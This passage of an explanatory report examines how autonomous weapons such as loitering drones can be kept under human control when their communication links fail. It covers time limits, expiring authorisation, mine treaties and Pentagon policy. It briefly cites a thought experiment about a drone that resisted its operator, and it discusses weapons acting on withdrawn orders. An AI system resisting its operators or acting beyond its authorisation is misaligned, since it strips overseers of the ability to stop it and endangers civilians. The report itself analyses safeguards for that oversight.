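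A commander can do something similar by limiting the type of target, the area and the time. She might allow a drone to attack only one model of military radar, in a valley with no villages, for the next 30 minutes. She doesn't know exactly what the drone will hit, but she has ruled out nearly everything that would worry her.

Some people place control even earlier, in the whole process that leads to an attack. The Dutch government has argued that commanders can exercise meaningful control when they plan an operation. Australia describes a longer chain, which Devitt's 2023 chapter *Meaningful Human Command* summarises. It runs from the laws and design choices that shape a weapon, through testing and training, to the government's decision to deploy it and the military's decision to use it under particular targeting rules. Hepworth and colleagues similarly argue that a chain of responsibility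 always exists, because people make decisions at every stage before deployment.

This is a good answer to the claim that nobody is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, but a weaker one to the problem of stale information, because every stage comes before launch. Suppose five offices approve an attack on an empty valley, and a family moves in an hour later. All five approvals rest on the same outdated fact, so a sixth would not have helped.

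Armed forces haven't always been satisfied with limits set before launch. The original version of Britain's Brimstone missile searched a designated area for armoured vehicles and attacked what it found. This way of choosing targets didn't fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently asked for a version that let the crew mark the target with a laser.

### Can a commander treat a weapon like a subordinate?

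Hepworth and colleagues propose meaningful human command as an alternative to micro-managing machines. They model it on mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army. Mission command suits a battlefield with heavy jamming because subordinates who know the purpose of an operation don't have to keep asking for instructions.

Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a fictional unarmed robot vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to stay concealed, and to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a 7% detour. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when she later hears about it.

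That's reasonable for an ambulance, because waiting could kill the patient, but it would be dangerous for a weapon, because its limits would loosen just as its information got worse. If a drone has permission to attack a radar in one valley, losing its link doesn't justify searching the next one. Devitt considers a drone that normally relies on its camera, intelligence reports and an operator's confirmation. If it loses everything except the camera, it may no longer have good enough grounds to attack and may have to withdraw.

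Machines also make poor subordinates under mission command. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a central part of it, doesn't apply to machines, and that a commander's intent carries over to them only in some circumstances. A lieutenant who has lost radio contact knows why she was sent to destroy a radar. If she sees soldiers from both armies sharing cigarettes, she may work out that the fighting is over. A drone's target profile describes the radar but not the reason for attacking it.

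People can also fail to accept that a war has ended. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese officer, went on fighting in the Philippines until 1974 because he dismissed reports of Japan's surrender as enemy tricks. He gave up only after his former commander travelled to the island and cancelled his orders in person.

Devitt's chapter proposes a more formal arrangement, modelled on the advance care directives in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to speak for themselves. A commander could sign a similar "advance control directive" for a machine that will be out of contact. It would describe the approved missions, the terrain and weather in which the machine may operate, the commander's goals, the risks she accepts, and who is responsible for what.

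Before signing, the commander would rehearse the mission in simulations with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. The simulations would slow down very fast operations and speed up very slow ones so that people could examine the machine's choices at a human pace. The machine would keep a record and send it to the commander when contact resumed. Devitt claims that any justified use of an autonomous weapon should have such a directive, but not that having one makes the weapon acceptable.

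Devitt acknowledges that the medical comparison also exposes a weakness. There is a lot of evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition can change quickly and in ways nobody discussed. Devitt replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a few functions, so planners may be able to foresee enough of what it will do. But even a restricted drone can face events in the valley that planners didn't foresee. A doctor or relative can also interpret a patient's directive when it doesn't fit the situation, whereas a drone without a communication link can't consult anyone.

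Devitt's suggested contents for a directive have no separate entry for when the permission ends. A commander could include this in the mission limits, and for a weapon it may be the most important thing to write down.

### Why a long search isn't like a shell

Gunners generally know roughly where and when their shells will land. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know this about its strikes, and the ICRC concludes that she must judge in advance every strike it might carry out, allowing for changes she could reasonably foresee. That includes strikes on anything that might trigger the weapon, anywhere in the search area, at any time while it is active.

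The commander's work before launch grows quickly with the area and length of the search. If a radar could be hidden in any of 20 places in the valley, and conditions at each place could change every half hour, a six-hour search has 20 × 12 = 240 combinations of place and time to consider, compared with one for a missile aimed at a single radar. Limits on area and time make the task manageable by removing most of these combinations.

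Time also gives the original reasons longer to lapse. Suppose there is a 10% chance in any hour of a change that ought to stop the attack, such as a ceasefire or the arrival of civilians. If each hour is independent, then after *t* hours:

chance of at least one such change = 1 − 0.9ᵗ

The chance is about 0.35% for a two-minute flight and about 47% for a six-hour search that ends in a strike. Cutting the search to 30 minutes would reduce the chance to about 5%. The 10% figure is invented, and the real figure would be much lower in an empty desert than on the edge of a city.

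A drone that can wait for hours also differs from artillery because a commander can launch it without any reason to think there is a target, in the hope that one appears. A gunner needs such a reason, because a shell fired at an empty field is wasted. The commander may therefore know less at launch than the gunner does, and she also has to predict further ahead.

Under a useful test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, a commander controls an outcome if she could give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it wouldn't happen without that order. She can be fairly confident that the situation she has just examined will stay similar for two minutes, but over six hours she may not even know which differences to plan for.

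The ICRC says that instructions issued in advance aren't sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel an attack continues after it begins. A technical feature such as automatic deactivation doesn't satisfy that duty by itself either. But the ICRC doesn't treat every long search as unlawful, especially when the targets have a stable legal status, as military radars do. If an army sends loitering weapons against radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system, it may also count each strike's contribution to that attack when it weighs the likely civilian harm, provided the larger attack has definite limits.

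### Tracking and tracing

A commander might meet all these legal duties and still have her drone do something she no longer wants. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) offers an account of control that helps with such cases. It draws on a theory of free will in which people are responsible for their actions when those actions respond to reasons.

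Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control. "Tracking" requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. "Tracing" requires that people can always trace the system's actions to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understands what the system can do and can answer for those actions.

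Neither condition for meaningful human control requires a communication link. A drone without a link still tracks the commander's reasons if it detects the family beside the radar and turns away. Even with a perfect link, a drone may not be under meaningful human control if its operator merely presses a button when prompted.

A weapon that continues after the reason for launching it has lapsed fails the tracking condition. If a drone was launched in self-defence, the reason lapses when the danger passes. If it was launched to destroy enemy radars during a war, the reason still holds if a radar stops transmitting, but lapses when there is a ceasefire.

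Suppose the ceasefire never comes and the drone hits the radar. The commander gets what she wanted, but if the drone would have attacked during a ceasefire too, the result matched her reasons only by luck. Devitt describes a similar idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A soldier who would believe that a man was a civilian even if it were false doesn't know that the man is a civilian.

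One objection is that a shell would also fail this test, since it responds to nothing after the gun fires. One answer is to treat the crew, the gun and the shell as a single system, which responds to reasons until the crew fires and then stops responding for a short time. Tracking would then be a matter of degree, and a longer interruption would mean less tracking. A six-hour search without a suitable rule for stopping would interrupt tracking for 180 times as long as a shell's two-minute flight.

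This account also explains why a clear chain of responsibility isn't enough. A commander might sign a careful directive, understand the drone thoroughly and accept full responsibility for a strike that happens three hours into a ceasefire. Tracing would succeed, and investigators would know whom to question, but the drone would still have attacked for a reason that no longer existed.

A long search can weaken tracing too. The engineer may understand the recognition software but know nothing about the valley, while the commander knows the valley but not the software. If neither could have foreseen the strike, it may be hard to hold either responsible, especially for a war crime, which usually requires intent or knowledge.

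### The same radar after two minutes and after six hours

Suppose the commander can attack the radar with either of two weapons, and neither has a link after launch. A missile would fly straight to the radar in two minutes. A drone would search the valley for up to six hours for a radar of the same type, with no rule for detecting a ceasefire. In each case a ceasefire begins halfway through, and the weapon destroys the radar at the end. The positions would judge the two attacks roughly as follows:

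| Position | Two-minute flight | Six-hour search |
|---|---|---|
| Control before launch | Under control, like a shell | Under control if she set tight enough limits on target, area and time |
| Control across the whole targeting process | Under control | Under control if the people at each stage planned for a search this long |
| Meaningful human command, from Hepworth and colleagues | Little to delegate, since she chose the target | Doubtful, because the drone can't apply her intent to a ceasefire |
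| Advance control directive, from Devitt | A simple directive would do | Adequate only if the directive dealt with a possible ceasefire |
| ICRC | Probably adequate if she took all feasible precautions before launch | Adequate only if she could assess every possible strike and had no feasible alternative that a person could stop |
| Tracking and tracing | Tracking fails for one minute, but tracing holds | Tracking fails for three hours, though tracing may hold |

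The positions mostly agree about the missile. They disagree about the drone largely because the first two require people to have made careful decisions before launch, while tracking requires that the weapon would respond if the reasons for those decisions disappeared.

Timing and location matter as well as duration. If a ceasefire has been announced for noon, launching a missile with a two-minute flight at 11:59 is harder to justify than launching a six-hour search the previous evening, which would end well before noon. A short flight into a crowded street may also be riskier than a long search over empty sea. Duration matters because a longer search allows more time for things to change, including things the commander cannot predict.

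Orders given before launch can therefore count as meaningful control, on a reasonable understanding of the term, if the commander can foresee what might remove the reason for the attack and the weapon can detect it and respond as instructed. If she can't foresee it, or the weapon can't detect it, permission to attack needs to end before such a change becomes likely. The missile comes close enough to meeting this standard because little can change in two minutes. The drone doesn't meet it, because a ceasefire is foreseeable during a war and its orders wouldn't make it stop for one.

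## Which safeguards make a weapon stop when its operator cannot reach it?

A time limit is the most dependable way to stop the drone that is still hunting the silent radar after the ceasefire, because the drone needs only a clock to follow it. A rule about ceasefires would depend on news that can't reach the drone. Designers also have to decide what an armed drone should do after the time limit ends its attack, when it has limited fuel and nobody can tell it where to go.

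### What should a weapon do when the link fails?

Designers can choose from five main lost-link behaviours, and each carries a different risk:

| Behaviour | Main risk | Where it makes most sense |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The weapon carries out an order that the commander has withdrawn | The last seconds of an attack on a target that a person has just checked |
| Wait | Fuel runs down and the information behind the order gets older | Places where most outages are short |
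| Return | A live warhead flies over friendly troops, and the enemy may follow it to the launch crew | Reusable drones with spare fuel and reliable navigation |
| Disarm | The weapon falls on somebody or leaves explosives behind | Areas that people can later search and clear |
| Self-destruct | The explosion happens where no operator can see who is nearby | Open sea or empty land |

A drone told to wait will eventually run out of fuel, so it needs a second instruction, such as to fly home after five minutes.

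A drone that has to save fuel for the flight home has less time to search. If it can stay in the air for 60 minutes and its search area is 25 minutes away, it can search for only 10 minutes, compared with 35 if it doesn't have to return. An army that buys cheap, expendable drones may not want to give up that much search time. The drone also has to find its way home, which is harder if the enemy is jamming satellite navigation as well as its communication link.

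A drone that can't get home can disarm itself before it comes down, or it can self-destruct. If it disarms itself, somebody has to find and clear the explosives. Devitt suggests that an advance control directive include a plan for retrieving damaged machines, and disarmed weapons would need one too. Self-destruction leaves less to clear, but nobody can undo it if the link comes back a minute later. Planners can make either option safer by choosing, before launch, an empty place for the drone to come down.

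Safeguards that trigger when a weapon loses its communication link don't help with a weapon like the Russian V2U, which apparently has no link. Its limits have to apply from the moment of launch.

### Limits on area, target type and time

Commanders can limit where a weapon searches, what it may attack and how long it may search. The Pentagon's directive tells designers that a weapon unable to finish an engagement within its limits should end it or request operator input. Each kind of limit relies on different equipment, so the limits fail in different ways.

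An area limit works only if the drone can determine its position. If satellite navigation fails, the drone may leave the valley without detecting this. One remedy is to shrink the permitted area as the position becomes less certain. Suppose the area is a square with sides of 10 km, and the drone's estimated position could be wrong by up to 2 km. If the drone stays at least 2 km inside every edge, it can search a square with sides of 6 km, or 36% of the original area.

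A limit on target type relies on recognition software, which smoke or a decoy can mislead. Even when the software correctly identifies a radar, it does not detect the crew's intentions.

A time limit depends on nothing outside the drone, so it is the hardest of the three safeguards for an enemy to interfere with. It is also the crudest, because it ends justified and unjustified attacks alike.

Timers can fail as well. NASA's *Redundant Verification of Critical Command Timing* (1997) describes a spacecraft with a defective countdown timer. Engineers had written a fix but left it out of a software update, and the project had lacked the resources to build the separate back-up timer it had planned. The thrusters kept firing after they should have shut down, and the mission ended. A weapon whose only safeguard is a timer in its main software could fail in the same way.

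In a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, independent researcher Burak Oktenli proposes a more robust arrangement, in which the final check on permission is outside the AI system, ideally in hardware the system can't control. His main worry is that an enemy who can manipulate the system's inputs may be able to change what it treats as permitted, so the check should be somewhere those inputs can't affect it. This separation would also protect against an ordinary software fault like NASA's.

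### Permission that expires

A fixed time limit ends the attack even if the link is working and the commander still wants the radar destroyed. An expiring authorisation avoids this because the commander can renew it before it lapses. If she can't reach the drone to renew it, her permission expires after a set time and the attack ends. Oktenli recommends a similar default for high-stakes actions, in which the weapon holds for a limited period, then aborts if it has not received authorisation.

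Spacecraft engineers have long used a similar device, called a command-loss timer. According to NASA's *Chapter 11*, part of an introduction to spaceflight, every command from Earth resets the timer to a chosen value, such as a week. If the timer reaches zero, the spacecraft's software responds as if its receiver or a related part has failed, and switches to back-up equipment to restore contact.

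Morgan explains in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* that this search for contact usually repeats until a command arrives. JPL is the NASA laboratory that builds many planetary probes. Its engineers normally make automatic responses stop after a while, but not this one, because a spacecraft that can't receive commands is useless. A drone could give up its permission to attack and likewise keep trying to restore the link.

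The comparison with spacecraft does not extend to critical events, such as a planetary encounter that will happen only once. JPL's designers have the spacecraft put finishing the event ahead of its own safety. For a weapon, the closest equivalent is an attack, which the expiring authorisation is supposed to stop.

How long should the permission last? Suppose, purely for illustration, that outages last three minutes on average and follow an exponential distribution. This means that many are short, a few are long, and the time already spent waiting doesn't change how much longer the outage is likely to last. Suppose also that the commander renews the permission continuously while the link works. Then:

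chance that an outage outlasts a limit of *t* minutes = e^(−*t*/3)

The drone would stand down in about 19% of outages with a five-minute limit and about 4% with a ten-minute limit. The longer limit would therefore save about 15 searches per 100 outages, but the drone could act on a withdrawn order for up to ten minutes instead of five.

Because most outages end before either limit, the drone would spend an average of 2.4 minutes per outage out of contact with permission to attack under the five-minute limit, and 2.9 minutes under the ten-minute limit. Doubling the limit therefore adds only 0.5 minutes on average. But an enemy can keep jamming for much longer than a passing hill blocks a signal, and during a long outage the drone would keep its permission to attack until the limit expired. In places with heavy jamming, the maximum time is a better guide than the average.

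Either limit would be a large improvement on a six-hour search that nobody can stop. If the chance of a change that ought to end the attack were 10% in any hour, it would be about 0.9% in five minutes and 1.7% in ten, compared with 47% in six hours.

A person has to renew the drone's permission for the renewal to serve its purpose. Many links carry automatic signals that confirm the connection is working. If a designer let these signals renew the permission, the drone would keep it even if the commander had stopped paying attention.

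Frequent renewal requests can overload an operator. If she supervises 20 drones and each needs a renewal every five minutes, she gets a request every 15 seconds. If each decision takes 8 seconds, the requests would take more than half her time, and she might soon approve them out of habit. Renewing less often or supervising fewer drones would give her time to think. She could also renew a whole group at once, though she would then know less about each drone.

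Aborting isn't always safe either. A commander may lose the chance to destroy a radar if authorisation expires while a drone is searching for it, and a ship's crew may die if authorisation for their defensive gun expires when a missile is seconds away. Expiring authorisation therefore suits weapons that travel far from their operators better than it suits a gun whose crew are aboard the same ship and can switch it off by hand.

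### What mine law already requires

States agreed more than a century ago that some weapons must stop working when nobody controls them. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 forbids laying drifting naval mines that explode when a ship touches them, unless the mines are designed to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them.

The treaty also requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes to become harmless if they miss. It doesn't cover missiles, but a similar rule would have applied to the HARM anti-radar missile that hit a house near Sofia in 1999, if it had lost track of the radar it was targeting.

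The one-hour rule resembles an authorisation that expires. The hour starts when control ends, however carefully the crew chose where and when to lay the mine. If states applied the rule to drones, the hour would presumably start when the link failed, or at launch if there was never a link. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a commander's careful orders can keep a weapon under control for as long as it flies.

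The treaty binds only its parties, and only in wars where every country fighting has joined it. It also doesn't cover modern influence mines, which detect a ship without touching it. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a US Naval War College article, the treaty has never strictly applied in any war, but it has influenced the customary law on sea mines.

The rules for land mines are more precise. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty framework in which states also discuss autonomous weapons. The protocol requires two mechanisms in anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance:

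- A self-destruction mechanism must destroy the mine within 30 days, with a failure rate of no more than 10%.
- A back-up must make the mine inoperable by permanently using up a part it needs, such as a battery. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

So if an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may fail to destroy themselves in the first month, but no more than 10 may still work after four. If the first mechanism fails as often as the protocol allows, the back-up can fail in only 1% of the remaining mines:

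0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one in 1,000

An army may lay anti-personnel mines by hand without these mechanisms, but generally only inside a marked and fenced area that soldiers monitor, and it must usually clear the mines before leaving. The protocol in effect lets an army choose between a weapon that stops itself and a weapon that people watch, while a drone with a broken link and no time limit has neither safeguard.

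The protocol's rule for scattered anti-vehicle mines comes even closer to addressing a threat that has ended. As far as feasible, these mines must have a back-up designed to disable them when they no longer serve the military purpose for which they were placed. But a mine can't detect that its purpose has ended any better than a drone can, so in practice designers have to estimate how long the purpose will last and set the mine's lifetime to match.

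The protocol came into force in December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' official status record, *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*. The protocol's limits of 30 and 120 days would be far too long for a drone that flies for hours, but its method of setting a maximum failure rate and requiring a second mechanism that doesn't depend on the first would work well.

### How should a weapon regain its permission?

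A time limit on the drone's permission achieves very little if the permission lapses after five minutes but is restored when the link comes back for two seconds.

In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli considers a loitering munition that loses its link while its satellite navigation becomes unreliable and smoke obscures its camera. Its software correctly withdraws permission to attack, but then restores it all at once after a single clean position update or a few seconds of steady camera tracking.

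He proposes that the weapon should lose its permission as soon as a mandatory condition fails. It should regain permission only after good evidence has lasted for some time, an independent source has confirmed that evidence, an operator has given fresh input, or some combination of these.

A household thermostat uses the same principle, which engineers call hysteresis. It might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so the boiler doesn't keep switching on and off at 20. For a weapon, the gap between the two thresholds also makes deception harder. Suppose an enemy jams the drone for nine seconds out of every ten. If one second without jamming restores permission, the drone regains it six times a minute, at moments the enemy chooses. A drone that needs 30 seconds in a row without jamming would never regain permission, because each break lasts only one second.

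Requiring confirmation from a second, independent source makes it less likely that a target is wrongly confirmed. If two sensors each wrongly confirm the target 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong 1% of the time. But if they share a faulty map or repeat the same outdated report, both could still be wrong 10% of the time.

Spacecraft engineers often put the delay before the response to a fault instead. Morgan describes filters that ignore a fault until it has appeared in several consecutive readings, so that a brief glitch doesn't interrupt the mission. Oktenli would accept more interruptions because a weapon that acts on bad evidence may kill the wrong people. His rule still allows the five-minute limit, since planners can tolerate short outages if they decide beforehand which conditions are mandatory and how long the drone can go without a link.

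Oktenli also wants the restored permission to keep depending on the evidence that justified it. If the drone starts following a different vehicle before it attacks, or its software version changes, the drone would have to qualify for permission again. This would help with the scattered tanks, because a drone that lost its original tank couldn't use that permission to attack the next one it found.

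Better evidence about a target can't show whether the commander still wants to attack it, though. When permission lapses because nobody renewed it, only a person should be able to restore it, and the drone should check for a stop order as soon as the link returns. Oktenli lists fresh operator input as one of several possible conditions, but for this kind of lapse it needs to be compulsory.

The proposal has had little public testing. Oktenli (2026) has released a drone simulation, with data from 250 runs, in which the software adjusts the drone's authority according to how reliable its information is. The simulation may show that the rules can work together in software, but it is the author's own and isn't evidence about a weapon in service.

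### Could an enemy use jamming to create a safe area?

If jamming makes weapons stand down, an enemy has a good reason to jam all the time. This objection is hard to dismiss, because jamming is a major reason Ukraine put attack software on drones like the Bumblebee. A rule that made every drone abort its attack as soon as its link failed would let jamming stop them again.

Oktenli replies that the enemy is attacking links and sensors anyway. A weapon that keeps full permission to fire while jammed is still affected, because it attacks with worse information. He also points out that a weapon that loses permission to fire could still navigate, watch the target, pass data to other units, move to a better position or fly back to a chosen area. Planners could also let it attack some types of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed.

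The reply meets only part of the objection. A drone that circles above a radar and watches doesn't stop it from guiding missiles, and the enemy may need protection for only ten minutes. A rule that slowly restores the drone's permission to attack can help the enemy, because occasional bursts of jamming might be enough to keep the drone from regaining it. Safeguards of this kind will sometimes prevent an army from destroying a target, and soldiers may die if that target later attacks them.

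But planners can reduce this drawback by choosing the time limit carefully. The Underdog software's longest unaided approach would take about 100 seconds at 20 metres a second. If permission lasted two minutes after the link failed, the drone could finish that attack despite the jamming. The same limit would end a six-hour search two minutes after the weapon lost contact. Jamming would then protect the enemy from weapons still looking for a target, but often not from one already diving at a target a person had chosen.

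The limit could also vary with the surroundings. Oktenli would let a weapon gather more information or change position by itself, but would require a person to approve a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. Far out at sea, where there may be nobody else nearby, a military could reasonably allow a longer search without contact.

### Testing whether a weapon really stops

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems under realistic conditions. Testers must combine live systems with simulations to explore failures and safely study how a system performs in "degraded states". They must also support monitoring of systems already in service, including automated ways to disengage and to return to safer modes or earlier software versions if something goes wrong.

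The manual doesn't prescribe a test in which testers cut the link and check whether the weapon stops. It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until there are better methods for testing them. It therefore doesn't cover the type of software in Colonel Hamilton's thought experiment about a drone that resisted its operator.

Live tests alone would struggle to show that a safeguard is reliable enough. Suppose an army adopted the standard for scattered mines and wanted no more than one drone in 1,000 to remain able to attack after its permission expired. If it tested *n* drones and none of them failed, it could be 95% confident of meeting the standard only if:

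0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is no more than 0.1% requires about 3,000 tests without a failure. Showing that it is no more than 10% requires 29. The AARGM-ER missile completed one weapon test in fiscal year 2025.

Engineers can test a stop rule without destroying a drone each time. They can run a timer and its safety circuit thousands of times on a bench, and repeatedly fly the same unarmed drone with its link switched off. They can also simulate rarer combinations of faults, but this can reveal only problems that the simulation represents.

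The manual requires testers to deliver reports but doesn't itself require anyone to publish them. There appear to be no public results showing how often any American weapon stops as intended when its communication link fails, or how it behaves when the link returns.

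## What do national policies and military doctrine require?

The United States doesn't require a weapon to stop attacking just because its communication link has failed. From 2012 to 2023, Pentagon policy forbade some drones to choose new targets in that situation, but the current policy omits this rule. It keeps a more general rule that a weapon must end an attack or get new input from an operator if it can't finish the attack within its limits.

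Both rules come from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It binds only the Defense Department. The CIA, which has also used armed drones, does not have to follow it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023).

### The 2012 rule on lost communications

The Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), dealt with lost links in one sentence, which covered semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. Designers had to make sure that if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not "autonomously select and engage" targets that an authorised person hadn't already selected.

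If the brigade's operator had selected one radar before the link failed, this rule would have barred the drone from choosing a second. The drone could still have hit the first radar, even after a ceasefire, because the rule restricted only the choice of new targets. The Bumblebee strike in Borysivka would have complied for the same reason.

The rule had other gaps. It didn't apply to autonomous weapons. It didn't define "degraded", so designers had to decide how bad a link could get before the rule took effect. It's also unclear whether a loitering munition, which is both the aircraft and the warhead, counted as an unmanned platform.

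The 2012 text also did not define "specific target groups", although a weapon could go on attacking a group that an operator had selected. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 text, considers the definition added in 2023 the most significant clarification in the new version (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023).

The replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has no sentence about what a semi-autonomous weapon must do when communications fail. Neither Scharre's notes on the changes nor Human Rights Watch's comparison mentions the deletion, and there appears to be no public explanation for it.

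The deletion probably matters less than it seems. Even in 2012, the rule was mainly a condition for easier approval. Semi-autonomous weapons that met it could go through ordinary procurement, while weapons outside the listed categories needed approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. So the directive arguably allowed a drone that searched for new targets after losing its link, if those officials approved it.

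The 2023 text uses a different rule to similar effect. A semi-autonomous weapon now avoids senior review only if its designers don't intend it to work as an autonomous weapon in any mode. A drone that takes targets from its operator while the link works, but finds its own targets once the link is lost, has an autonomous mode and therefore needs senior approval. So does an older drone that gains this mode through a software update.

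The 2012 rule gave better protection against accidents than the current one. If an operator selects a truck, the link fails, and the tracking software mistakenly switches to a bus, the drone still counts as semi-autonomous because nobody intended it to choose a new target. The 2012 rule required designers to prevent this error, but they now have only a general duty to minimise failures, which the U.S. Department of Defense defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

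### When must a weapon end an attack?

The general rule about ending attacks has become stricter. The 2012 version covered only time, requiring a weapon that couldn't complete an engagement in the time its commander and operator intended to terminate it or "seek" more operator input before continuing. The 2023 version adds limits on area and other operational and environmental constraints. It also changes "seek" to "obtain", so a weapon that exceeds these limits must receive the input before it can continue.

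The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters for a weapon without a communication link. The 2012 text could be read generously as allowing a drone to continue its attack after sending a request that nobody received. Under the new wording, the drone needs a reply to continue, so without a link it has to end the attack.

Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. That seems right, but the directive sets no maximum time or area. The limits only have to match what the commander and operator intend, so they can be very loose. If the commander intended a six-hour search, the drone could hit the radar near the end of the sixth hour and still comply with this rule, even if a ceasefire had begun three hours earlier.

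Losing the link doesn't by itself trigger the rule, but a commander could make it do so by setting an operational constraint that the drone may attack only if it has heard from her in the last five minutes. The current directive therefore allows authorisation to expire but doesn't require it. It also doesn't specify what the drone should do after it ends the attack, including whether it should return, disarm or destroy itself.

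The Pentagon has softened the rule's wording. In 2012, the directive required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way, but it now requires them to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will. Scharre and Human Rights Watch both consider this weaker. The new wording is more realistic, since no number of tests can guarantee that a weapon will always stop, but the directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient. States can agree on a maximum failure rate, as they did in the protocol on land mines.

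Trained operators must also have clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the 2023 directive incorporates, call for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

Neither requirement solves the commander's problem. A procedure for switching off the drone doesn't help if the command can't reach it. A drone that follows its orders and destroys a radar during a ceasefire may not have shown any unintended behaviour. The ethical principles apply only to AI, so they might not cover an older anti-radiation weapon that just follows a signal.

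### Supervised weapons with nobody nearby

Some autonomous weapons do not need senior review if an operator supervises them. In 2012 this exemption covered weapons defending bases, ships and other platforms with people on them against urgent or mass attacks. According to Scharre, the weapon had to be in the same place as people, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned.

The 2023 directive extends the exemption to networked weapons that defend a base from another location, and to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. In both versions of the directive, exempted weapons may target objects but not people.

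This change may matter more when a link is lost than the deleted sentence does. The crew of USS El Paso could stop their Phalanx gun without a radio. If the Navy put the gun on an uncrewed ship, nobody could stop it once the link was lost. The Pentagon would still class the gun as operator-supervised, and it could still skip senior review.

Scharre also notes that weapons defending uncrewed vehicles don't have to be responding to urgent or mass attacks. They are still subject to the rule on ending engagements. A cautious designer might make an uncrewed ship's gun hold fire whenever it lost contact with its supervisor, but an enemy could then jam the link and attack the defenceless ship. Tightly limiting the area the gun may defend would be a more workable safeguard, at least far from other traffic.

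### Who checks that weapons comply?

Most autonomous weapons outside these exemptions need senior approval. Before development begins, three officials must verify that the weapon is designed to end an engagement or obtain operator input when it can't stay within its limits. They must also verify that the design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. Three officials must approve the weapon again before the military fields it.

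The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. In 2012, the three reviewing officials had to request a waiver together, but now any one of four officials can request it. The current text no longer says that the waiver can't cover the legal review, although another paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. A waiver removes the senior officials' review, but the general rule on ending engagements still applies.

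The public knows little about how the Pentagon uses the process. According to Human Rights Watch, a spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed senior review. At a briefing in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about how it applies the directive.

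The 2019 statement may simply reflect that many American weapons are exempt because they are semi-autonomous or defensive. But outsiders can't tell whether the rule on ending engagements has ever changed a weapon's design or kept one out of service.

### What might the 2026 revision change?

The presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced that it has issued the new version, so it's unclear whether the update will keep the rule on ending engagements or restore the rule on lost communications.

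The Pentagon may have met the deadline without announcing it. It cleared the 2012 and 2023 directives for public release, but it doesn't publish all of its important policies. In April 2026, it approved new doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets but did not disclose this, according to a Bloomberg article that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

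A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hasty revision. He quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He listed geographic limits and the ability to terminate among the existing directive's safeguards.

Gallego asked Hegseth six questions, including how the new directive would prevent attacks on American troops, what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and how the Pentagon would stop an enemy from manipulating a weapon to cause such incidents. He worried that an enemy might do this so that allies would restrict American access to their bases. He did not mention lost communications in any of the questions, but a full answer about manipulation should cover them, since an enemy can jam a weapon's communication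 link and then show the weapon a decoy.

The unpublished targeting doctrine suggests where policy may be heading. According to NDTV, it says that humans currently initiate actions, and it anticipates future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If a person has to start each attack, losing contact prevents new attacks, but if software starts them and a person only monitors, that person can no longer prevent them once contact is lost.

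The doctrine also says that American forces may need completely autonomous systems, and that these pose serious moral and legal dilemmas. This passage is in a chapter on the future and doesn't authorise any particular weapon. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. That statement can be accurate only if "AI" excludes older automatic weapons such as Phalanx.

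Companies that supply the software have less power to set their own limits. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The AI company Anthropic then refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against it.

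Arms Control Today takes the January order to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. That's plausible, but the "any lawful use" requirement concerns what vendors must accept in their contracts and doesn't repeal the directive's rule on ending engagements.

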